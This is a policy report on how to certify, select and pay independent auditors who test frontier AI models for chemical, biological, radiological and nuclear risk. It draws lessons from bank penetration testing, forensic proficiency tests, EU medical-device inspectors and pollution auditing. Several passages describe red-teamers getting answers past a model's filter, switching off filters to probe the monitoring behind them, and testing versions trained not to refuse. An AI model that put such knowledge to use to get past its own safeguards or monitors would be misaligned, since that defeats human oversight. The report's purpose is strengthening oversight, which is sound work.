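No regulator has yet compared certified and uncertified testers on the same AI model, but other fields have used certified testers long enough to show some of the benefits and several of the ways the practice can fail. Banking is the closest match, because certified testers break into live computer systems under a regulator's supervision. Forensic laboratories offer better evidence on whether a test of competence predicts good work. The certification of medical devices in Europe is a warning, because an officially approved private body certified the maker of a dangerous product for more than a decade.

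### Certified attackers in British banks

Since 2014, British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST to test how well banks, insurers and other important financial firms would withstand a serious cyberattack. The regulator identifies the services the test should cover, and the firm hires the testers. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, one provider studies who might attack the firm and writes realistic scenarios, and another carries them out. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real intruder.

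Both companies and individuals have to qualify. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, the Bank accredits the testing company, which must also belong to CREST, the cybersecurity body that examines testers. The company must employ people who hold specific CREST certificates, including one for managing simulated attacks and one for carrying them out. These people sign off all the major work. CREST's syllabus (2024) covers law and risk as well as technique, and CREST expects candidates to respect legal and financial limits without making the test less effective.

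The scheme also protects testers from their clients. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. The bank must also report a provider that manipulates the results or uses underqualified staff. Certification alone couldn't stop a bank from hiring an excellent team and having it test only the strongest system.

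Certified testers find serious weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of large, closely regulated firms with strong reasons to defend themselves. Testers' tactics succeeded 469 times, or about 36 times per assessment. The testers exploited unpatched software, weak passwords, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets, and help desks that barely checked who was calling.

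The results don't show that certification made the difference, because no uncertified team attacked the same banks. Many of the weaknesses were also basic enough that a less skilled tester might have found them. After more than a decade of CBEST, regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Banks may not be fixing what testers find, or the firms that did badly in 2025 may not be the ones that did badly before, since regulators don't test every firm each year. Either way, the exam can only make testers better at finding flaws, and someone else has to make sure that the firm fixes them.

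### The leaked exam notes

In August 2020, files about two CREST exams appeared on GitHub and Dropbox with the branding of NCC Group, a large security company and CREST member. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that 25 of about 400 files contained worrying material, including notes people had written after sitting the exams. These were exams for testers of networks and web applications, not the simulated-attack exams that CBEST requires.

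An independent investigator traced the breaches to two occasions between 2012 and 2014, so CREST took at least six years to discover them. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*. CREST found no anomalies suggesting that NCC candidates had gained an advantage, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a candidate who had read the notes and passed comfortably would look much like one who had studied hard.

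CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for its employees and imposed new requirements on the company's processes, which NCC Group (2021) accepted. CREST did not expel the company. The chair of CREST's British arm, who was a director at NCC Group, stepped aside from the investigation, but the panel that reviewed the investigator's findings and recommended what to do consisted of people elected by CREST's member companies. CREST published its conclusions but kept the investigator's full report confidential, which angered many in the industry, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), a repost of coverage by The Register.

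A CBRN scheme would have more trouble handling cheating than CREST did, because nearly everyone able to judge a case would know the people involved. The scheme would need outsiders on its disciplinary panel, perhaps from medicine or aviation, and a rule requiring it to publish the panel's reasoning with the exam content removed.

### Europe's reliance on experience

The European Union also requires simulated attacks on its banks. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) notes that the largest banks must undergo them at least every three years, under a law on the financial sector's digital resilience. TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for these tests. The EU judges testers mostly by their experience, whereas Britain names the certificates they must hold. The table draws on the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)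 2025/1190* (2025) and the British guide.

| | CBEST | EU rules for external testers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of individual skill | Specified CREST certificates, from exams that regulators have assessed | Detailed CVs and any appropriate certificates that the market recognises |
| Team | Includes certified people who sign off the major work | A manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each |
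| Record | Accreditation by the Bank of England | Five references, and five earlier assignments among the team |
| Length of the attack phase | About 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks |

The European approach is easier to start because nobody has to write an exam. A team can also meet some of the experience requirements collectively. But the approach would exclude most AI testers. At the end of 2026, a five-year rule would require a manager to have red-teamed AI models since 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The rule also depends on experience bringing skill, and evidence from forensic science gives little support for that.

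If a bank can't find testers who meet all the conditions, it may hire others and record how it will reduce the extra risk. It must show its evidence to the supervising authority before signing the contract, and the authority can block its choice. The EU's code of practice for AI has a similar exception, but an AI developer makes the first judgement about its evaluators alone. Giving the AI Office the same power to object in advance would be a small change, and it could help even before anyone has created a certificate for AI evaluators.

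European testers can also ask for a "leg-up" if they get stuck. The bank might give them access to an internal network so that they can attack the defences behind the one that stopped them. This makes up for real attackers having more time. Similarly, an AI developer could switch off a filter that testers failed to get past and let them attack the account monitoring behind it.

Both schemes encourage banks to change testers between tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) says that a new provider may bring different methods and a fresh outlook, and British regulators ask firms to explain why if they keep the same one. Rotation depends on having several good teams to choose from. OpenAI has relied on SecureBio for several models and might struggle to find another team with comparable experience of biology and AI.

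A full CBEST assessment takes nine to 12 months, far longer than SecureBio had to test GPT-6.2 Astra. A bank can wait that long because it will still be running much the same systems a year later, while an AI developer may have replaced its model twice. Bank testers also learn quickly whether an attack has worked, so they can improve with each attempt, whereas someone who gets a biological answer past a model's filter may never find out whether the answer was correct.

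### The firearms test that went wrong

Forensic examiners, who compare bullets or fingerprints and report whether two samples match, also rarely learn for certain whether they were right. Laboratories therefore use *proficiency tests*, in which the organiser knows the true answers. Accredited forensic laboratories have to take part, and examiners often cite their scores in court as proof of competence.

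Examiners usually make errors 1% of the time or less on firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a leading commercial provider. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that this low rate reflects how easy the tests are more than how skilled the examiners are. The tests are meant to be fairly easy for a competent person, and the president of CTS has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

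A 2023 test was much harder. Examiners received sample bullets from a known gun and had to decide whether four other bullets had come from it. Bullets 2, 3 and 5 came from a second gun, and bullet 4 from a gun of an obviously different type.

| Bullet | "Match" (wrong) | "No match" (right) | "Inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 88 | 135 |
| 3 | 51 | 92 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 275 | 3 |
| 5 | 53 | 92 | 135 |

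On the three difficult bullets, examiners wrongly declared a match 19.2% of the time. Excluding inconclusive answers, 161 of the remaining 433 answers (37%) were wrong. CTS accepted "inconclusive" as correct for those bullets, partly because it was the most common answer. An examiner could therefore get full marks by ruling out only the easy bullet and answering "inconclusive" on the difficult ones.

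The firearms examiners' professional association investigated and attributed the errors to the examiners. Some had assumed there must be a match somewhere, and others had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's rules. Scurich and Albright blamed the test more. Bullets from the same gun carried noticeably different marks, so some examiners received clearer samples than others. Both explanations are probably true, and the second means that 19.2% isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate in real cases. But the test exposed bad habits that years of easier tests had missed.

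A CBRN exam could drift the same way. If certification bodies compete for candidates, or developers want more testers quickly, exam setters will face pressure to choose flaws that most people can find. The scheme's owner should publish the pass rate and the spread of scores for each sitting, because an exam that nearly everyone passes can't separate good testers from adequate ones.

AI testers can also learn from how the examiners check each other's work. One examiner wrongly declared a match and asked a colleague to verify it. The colleague, who already knew the first answer, agreed. Scurich and Albright cite a European study in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. AI testers could adopt blind checking immediately at almost no cost. When two biologists grade a model's answers, neither should see the other's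 marks until both have finished.

### Testing people without telling them

The CTS tests are *declared*, so examiners know they are being tested. In a *blind* test, the sample is disguised as ordinary work. Blind tests should measure routine performance more accurately because people take more care when they know someone is watching. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a declared test arrives.

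The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory in Texas, has gone further with blind testing than most. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes blind tests in six of the laboratory's sections. To test the firearms section, quality staff fire real guns, mark the bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and package them to look like police evidence.

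*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 blind test cases between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one, but they called 225 of 558 comparisons (40.3%) inconclusive. They reached no conclusion in 74% of comparisons between items from different guns, compared with 31% for items from the same gun.

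The declared test of 2023 produced many false matches and the blind tests produced none, the reverse of what the theory predicts, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. Houston had only 11 examiners, two of whom had to agree on each conclusion, and its staff had deliberately included some poor samples for which "inconclusive" was a reasonable answer. Published error rates therefore can't show how much telling examiners about a test affects their results. Measuring that would require giving the same examiners equally difficult samples in both declared and blind tests.

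Houston's clean record is also too short to rule out occasional serious mistakes. If examiners made one in 6% of cases, they would still have about a 4% chance of completing 51 cases without one. The laboratory took more than five years to collect those 51 cases.

Neuman and colleagues found that neither experience (5.5 to 23 years) nor training programme made a significant difference to how often examiners reached a conclusion. This is weak evidence because the sample was only 11 people, but it is a reason to doubt rules that accept years of service in place of a test.

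Blind testing could work well for AI red teams. Without it, teams taking the exam with planted flaws would know they were being tested. A regulator could arrange for a developer to send a certified team what looks like a routine job, using a model with known abilities and safeguards in which the developer had planted flaws. AI has a big advantage over firearms here because every copy of a model is identical, so two teams can take exactly the same test, which is impossible with bullets.

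Red teams would test too few AI models to be blind-tested often. Houston's crime lab aims for blind tests to make up about 5% of its firearms work. At that rate, a team that tested ten models a year would get one blind test every two years. A regulator could learn something about the field by combining results across teams, but it would need many years to judge any one team.

The scheme would also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. The quality staff in Houston know which gun fired each bullet, but nobody should carry out a dangerous experiment to check whether a model's advice would work. Harmless experiments can replace some of the dangerous ones, but otherwise the examiners would have to rely on agreement among experts, which the 2023 test showed can reward people for avoiding a definite answer. A CBRN tester's equivalent of "inconclusive" is "we found no evidence of uplift".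 The scheme should record how often each team writes this about a model that others later find to be dangerous.

Testers may resent blind tests less than one might expect. In a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, those whose laboratories already used blind tests viewed them more favourably than those whose laboratories did not (*Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*). Familiarity might explain this, or laboratories with willing staff might have adopted the tests first.

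### Breast implants and Europe's approved inspectors

In banking and forensic science, the certified person examines the real system or sample, whereas qualified inspectors under European medical device law examine mostly documents. Before selling a device that carries more than a low risk, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private company that a national authority has designated to assess such products. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

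The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system and the implants' design file. PIP then filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, an estimated 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

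According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

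More skilled auditors might have become suspicious sooner, but the bigger problem was the task they were given. Certifying CBRN testers would help just as little if the audit consisted of checking a company's documents, as it may under the Illinois Act. The auditor needs to test the product that customers receive. With AI, part of this is fairly easy, because a digital fingerprint can show whether the model on sale is the one the testers examined. Checking the safeguards is harder, since the developer can change a filter or a setting at any time without changing the model.

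The EU tightened the rules in stages. In 2013, the European Commission set stricter criteria for designating notified bodies and recommended that they make unannounced visits. A 2017 regulation on medical devices, (EU) 2017/745, made such visits compulsory at least once every five years and required the inspectors to test samples of the product. It also required people who review a product to have four years of relevant professional experience, including two with the kind of device or technology they assess. Experts from the Commission and other countries now join the national authority in assessing each notified body.

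Journalists had already shown why notified bodies themselves needed checking. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same dangerous flaws as one its maker had recalled, and found a notified body willing to approve it. A regulator could run the same kind of blind test on a CBRN auditor by submitting a safety case with a serious error in it.

It is hard to say how much safer the reforms have made patients, but regulators can at least learn from reports of implants that rupture or wear out. Rising numbers of ruptures helped alert the French authorities to PIP. For AI models, regulators have no similar stream of small failures to show them that CBRN safeguards are weak, and no long-established technical standard for judging those safeguards.

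The reforms also created a backlog, because every notified body had to apply again under the new regulation and only about 20 had been approved when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers couldn't get their devices reassessed in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many existing products to the end of 2027 or 2028. If a law required certified CBRN testing from a fixed date, far fewer qualified people would be available to clear the backlog than there are for medical devices, and developers would have a strong argument for releasing their models without the testing.

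## How to choose and pay an auditor without a conflict of interest

The company that made PIP breast implants chose and paid the firm that certified it. AI developers also choose their outside testers, and often pay them. A certification exam can show that a tester can find a dangerous flaw, but a tester who would lose next year's contract by reporting the flaw may still understate it.

### How an auditor comes to depend on a developer

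An auditor can depend on a developer in at least eight ways, and not all of them involve a payment between the two.

| Tie | How it could show in a CBRN audit |
|---|---|
| Fees | An auditor that gets most of its income from one developer drops a test that would have delayed the launch |
| Repeat business | Reports become milder in the months before the contract comes up for renewal |
| Consulting work | A firm that helped design a biological filter last year now reports that the filter works |
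| Equity | A tester who still owns shares in the developer argues that a worrying score is a fluke |
| Model access | A team leaves out a finding because the developer might not offer it the next model |
| Hopes of a job | A tester avoids arguing with managers who may soon be interviewing applicants |
| Shared funders | A donor with a stake in the developer also pays the auditor's salaries |
| Friendship | An auditor accepts a former colleague's explanation instead of asking for the logs |

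A developer's choice of auditor can bias the result without anyone in the table lying. CBRN findings often depend on judgement, such as whether a model's help is "meaningful", and honest experts disagree. Suppose a quarter of auditors would find a borderline model acceptable. A developer that hired one at random would have a 25% chance of a favourable report. If it sounded out four and hired the most lenient, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to discourage such shopping around, but the terms would not stop it as long as the developer chooses the auditor.

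Limits on the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client are hard to apply in such a small industry. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, at equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each. It would need seven equal clients to stay below 15% and 11 to stay below 10%. A big accounting firm would meet either limit easily, but it may also want to sell the developer consulting work.

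Removing the fees would not make a tester independent, because even a charity that takes no money from developers needs access to their next models. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that might lead developers to withdraw this access. The pressure doesn't always suppress findings. SecureBio reported the lapse in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, and OpenAI kept working with it, but that fault took less than three weeks to fix. A finding that kept a model off the market for six months would put much more strain on the relationship.

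Share ownership is a difficult case because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them and were partly paid in shares, which can be difficult to sell at short notice if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. That compromise is reasonable for a software engineer who checks one log, but too lenient for the only virologist on a team, whose opinion may decide the biological finding even if someone else signs the report.

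Giving up shares is also a sacrifice. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes an official named Burns who moved across the country and gave up equity in Anthropic to take a post at the federal AI testing centre, then lost the job. That outcome may discourage others from making a similar move.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

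Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

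Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but re-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters improved. That reduction is modest compared with the differences between plants, but it happened without any change to the pollution limits or the penalties.

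Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so a lack of skill could not explain their false reports at the other plants. Certifying the auditors' competence would have done little to make those reports more accurate.

Assigning auditors at random and re-checking their reports should work better together than either does alone. Suppose an AI auditor expects $6 million in future fees from a developer, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points. An honest unfavourable report would then cost the auditor $3 million on average. If a second team re-checks a fifth of all reports and recognises 80% of the false ones it examines, a false report has a 16% chance of exposure. The penalty for a false report would have to exceed $18.75 million ($3 million ÷ 0.16) to make honesty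 more profitable. If a lottery decides who gets the next job, an honest report costs the auditor no future fees, and even a small penalty is enough. The calculation ignores conscience and reputation, which keep many auditors honest without these measures.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study can't show exactly how much each change contributed. Bond ratings offer some evidence on the separate effect of who pays. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P in the years between. After S&P also started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

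AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that would probably weaken the effect. Smoke contains a measurable amount of dust, so a re-check can show that a reading was wrong. A second team can rerun a benchmark or repeat an attack on a filter, but two biologists may honestly disagree about whether a model's answer would help an attacker. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of audit firms to assign to them. Its regulator could close plants that broke the rules, so owners had a reason to care what an honest auditor wrote.

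### What changed after Enron

American law took a different approach to financial auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not exposed. In 2000, Andersen had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The partner in charge has to hand over to someone else after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes a company's chief executive or finance chief, the firm has to wait a year before auditing that company again. A committee of independent directors, not the executives, hires the auditor and sets the fee. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three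 years. Companies still pay their own auditors under the Act.

The effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are hard to measure because it applied to almost every public company at once, leaving no comparison group. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and found signs that financial reporting had improved, but not enough evidence to say whether the benefits exceeded the costs, which fell most heavily on small companies.

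The evidence is strongest for the inspections. Some countries barred American inspectors from examining local audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with ones the inspectors could reach. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, a difference that did not exist before the inspections began. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they had been doing worse work than those who stayed.

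Researchers disagree about the ban on consulting. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who sold a lot of these services were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. An AI law should still ban auditors from checking their own work, because a firm that designed a filter is likely to miss the same weaknesses when it audits the filter. But if legislators have to choose, the evidence favours paying for re-checks over banning more services.

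Inspectors have conflicts of interest too. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because KPMG had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists reached KPMG through people it had hired from the PCAOB. A body that re-checks CBRN audits would need to choose its sample late and tell very few people, because a firm that knows which reports will be re-checked can take less care with the rest.

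Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### What the new state laws forbid

While Illinois legislators were debating SB 315 in May 2026, the Republican leader in the state senate complained that the bill would let his next-door neighbour be the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then clarified who could do the job. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly enacted, the neighbour would not be competent enough to qualify, but would easily meet the independence requirement.

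Under the Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the fee depend on the audit's results. A developer could not, for example, invest in a testing start-up and then hire it. The auditor's report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it and explain how the auditor manages them. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor would be barred because its pension fund owns a little of every large technology company.

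California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules on auditors' employment. A July 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The committee explained the bans as a way to prevent collusion. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, drops the ban on later employment and narrows the other ban to people whose job at the company substantially involved the subject of the audit.

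GovBuddy's copy of SB 813 lets an independent verification organisation charge the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". This wording should stop a developer from rewarding a friendly auditor with an inflated fee, although a reasonable rate is hard to judge when there are so few sellers. Each year the organisation must tell the state about changes in its funding, and the state must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend the organisation's designation.

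The table applies the three laws to seven situations.

| Situation | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit firm owns shares in the developer | Barred | Barred if likely to impair independence | State considers it when designating |
| The fee depends on the result | Barred | Only a general rule on independence | Barred |
| One developer provides 60% of the firm's income | No limit | No set limit | No set limit |
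| The firm designed the filter it is auditing | Not named | Barred | Not named |
| A tester worked on the model's safeguards at the developer six months ago | Report must disclose the conflict | Barred from that audit | Not named |
| A tester applies to the developer for a job during the audit | Report must disclose the conflict | Barred | Not named |
| A tester starts job talks the day after the audit ends | Not named | Allowed | Not named |

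AB 1405 closes the most obvious gaps and also protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report misconduct to the state. This protection may be more useful than some of the bans, because a junior tester is often the first to know that a partner has softened a finding.

The conflict in the last row is the hardest to regulate, because a tester can hope for a job with the developer without ever applying for one, and a rule against job talks cannot prevent that. A one-year ban on joining the developer would weaken that hope but might also deter people from becoming auditors, and there are already too few. Paying testers during the ban would make it less of a deterrent. For people moving the other way, Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it.

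All three laws let the developer choose its auditor and replace one it dislikes. Illinois requires developers to retain an auditor "annually", so renewal could come up every year.

### Who could choose the auditor, and who could pay

The six companies in the White House accord are hiring now, and a company that has to find an auditor within a few weeks will probably call people it already knows.

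**The developer hires the auditor.** This is the quickest arrangement, and the developer can pick a team that understands its systems. Companies could improve it at little cost by borrowing from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The board committee that each company in the accord has promised could choose the auditor, set the fee and approve any dismissal. This would help most at companies whose directors are independent of the chief executive. A single three-year appointment with no renewal would remove the auditor's yearly temptation to please the client.

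**Every large developer would pay into a fund, and an independent body would assign the auditors.** As in the Gujarat system, the body would draw each auditor by lot from a list of certified teams with the right expertise. Latham & Watkins note that Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. An amendment could add the cost of audits to that charge. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for many more auditors.

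Developers would object that a lottery might assign them a weak team, or one that also works for a competitor. They should be able to reject a team for a stated reason, but the body running the draw should decide whether the reason is good enough. Otherwise, developers could keep rejecting teams until they got the auditor they wanted.

With only two or three qualified biology teams on the list, everyone would know which teams were likely to do the audit. The lottery would still help, because a lenient report would not improve a team's chances of getting the next job. The lottery would not determine who controls access to the model, so the law would also have to require the developer to admit whichever team was picked.

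**An insurer pays for the audit.** Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so Brundage and colleagues consider them natural customers for accurate audits. This argument is weaker for CBRN risk than for most other risks. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and an attack causes $10 billion of damage. The insurer would bear 5% of the loss, so it has little financial reason to investigate the other 95%.

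**A federally funded research centre assesses the model.** The United States has research centres that work almost entirely for the government under long-term contracts. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department designate some of them, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about a model.

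Liu's proposal concerns the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The idea would suit nuclear risk even better, because the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are also federally funded research centres, and their staff have knowledge that no private team could match.

These centres depend instead on their sponsor, which has its own interests. SecureWorld reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. If an assessor that depended on Pentagon funding had failed an Anthropic model that spring, it would have looked compromised, however good its evidence. The sponsor of CBRN audits should be an agency that doesn't buy the models and isn't in dispute with their developers.

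*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, proposes stationing a team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still developing them. The proposal is modeled on the oversight of big banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners' remit would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not business decisions or content moderation.

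Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to audit first. Its August blueprint (ARI, 2026) proposes that government examiners check whether developers follow binding standards, and that accredited private auditors help only once their market is robust enough to resist capture. This order makes sense if private auditors will compete to please developers, but it requires the government to hire many scarce experts on public salaries.

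Government examiners would be free of most commercial ties but open to political pressure. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could use such a channel to push for a model's release or to punish its maker. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main AI bills in Congress would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders and a published record of its contacts with the White House would give it some protection.

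**Outside evaluators work inside the company.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies take in outside evaluators. Krywko reports that Amodei offered them access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, although the company could redact some material. The evaluators were meant to verify that companies were slowing the development of more capable models, but with that access they could also check CBRN safeguards. Such an offer is voluntary, and a later chief executive could withdraw it.

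| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main tie that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an auditor | Developer | Developer | Repeat business |
| Pool with random assignment | Independent body, by lot | All large developers | Hopes of a job |
| Insurer commissions the audit | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer's limited share of a catastrophe |
| Federally funded research centre | Defense Department | Federal sponsor | Sponsor's own interests |
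| Federal examiners in the company | Federal government | Federal government | Political pressure, friendship |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | Company's goodwill, friendship |

### Embedding and cultural capture

Auditors who share an office with a company's staff can come to see the company's way of doing things as normal, even if they are not corrupt. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies. He describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

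Bank supervision suggests that examiners can be captured by the firms they oversee, even when they work for the government. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside their own organisation. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

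Chiodo also gives the best reply, which is that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is no more useful than giving them none. An outsider who visits twice a year sees what the company has prepared. PIP's certifier stayed outside the company and missed the fraud. An auditor who works in the building can ask an engineer why a filter's threshold changed, and can notice if the engineer is reluctant to answer.

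Capture can also be managed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and moves them on after at most seven years. AI companies change so fast that one year might be a better limit for evaluators. The evaluators' employer should set their pay and promotion without asking the AI company's opinion of them, and evaluators should not attend the company's social events.

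The most useful safeguard would be to have different people collect the evidence and judge it. Staff embedded at the developer would gather logs, watch tests and interview engineers. A second team, which had never met the developer's employees, would read the evidence and write the finding on CBRN risk. The second team would miss some of what the embedded staff had learned, so it should be able to send them back with more questions.

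A regulator could test for capture with re-checks like those used in Gujarat. An outside team would repeat part of the embedded team's work on a random sample of models, without seeing the embedded team's conclusions. If the embedded evaluators kept rating the same safeguards more favorably than the outside team did, the regulator would have grounds to replace them before their year ended.

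## What access, time and staff an audit needs

An independent auditor can still miss a dangerous ability if it sees the wrong version of the model or has only a few days to test it. METR, which tests Anthropic's models for their effect on AI research, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through an API, which lets outside software send questions to the model (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR relied mainly on this material and used its own tests to complement it. A CBRN auditor working on those terms would largely repeat what the developer told it.

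### What each kind of access can show

Testing the public product is the best way to check whether a safeguard works in practice, because it is what customers get. But its refusals keep auditors from seeing what the model could do without safeguards, and it doesn't exist until launch, which is too late to inform a decision about release.

Testing a version trained not to refuse, with the filters off, shows what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard. Even then, an auditor can estimate an upper limit on the model's ability only if some of the tests are hard enough for it to fail. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not estimate such a limit. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. A biology team whose questions were too easy would have the same problem.

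The final version, with all its safeguards, shows how much of that ability an ordinary customer could reach. The two versions can give very different impressions. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Yet the company judged the final version's cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1. An auditor who saw only the bare model would have overestimated the product's risk, while one who saw only the final version would not have known how much depended on the safeguards.

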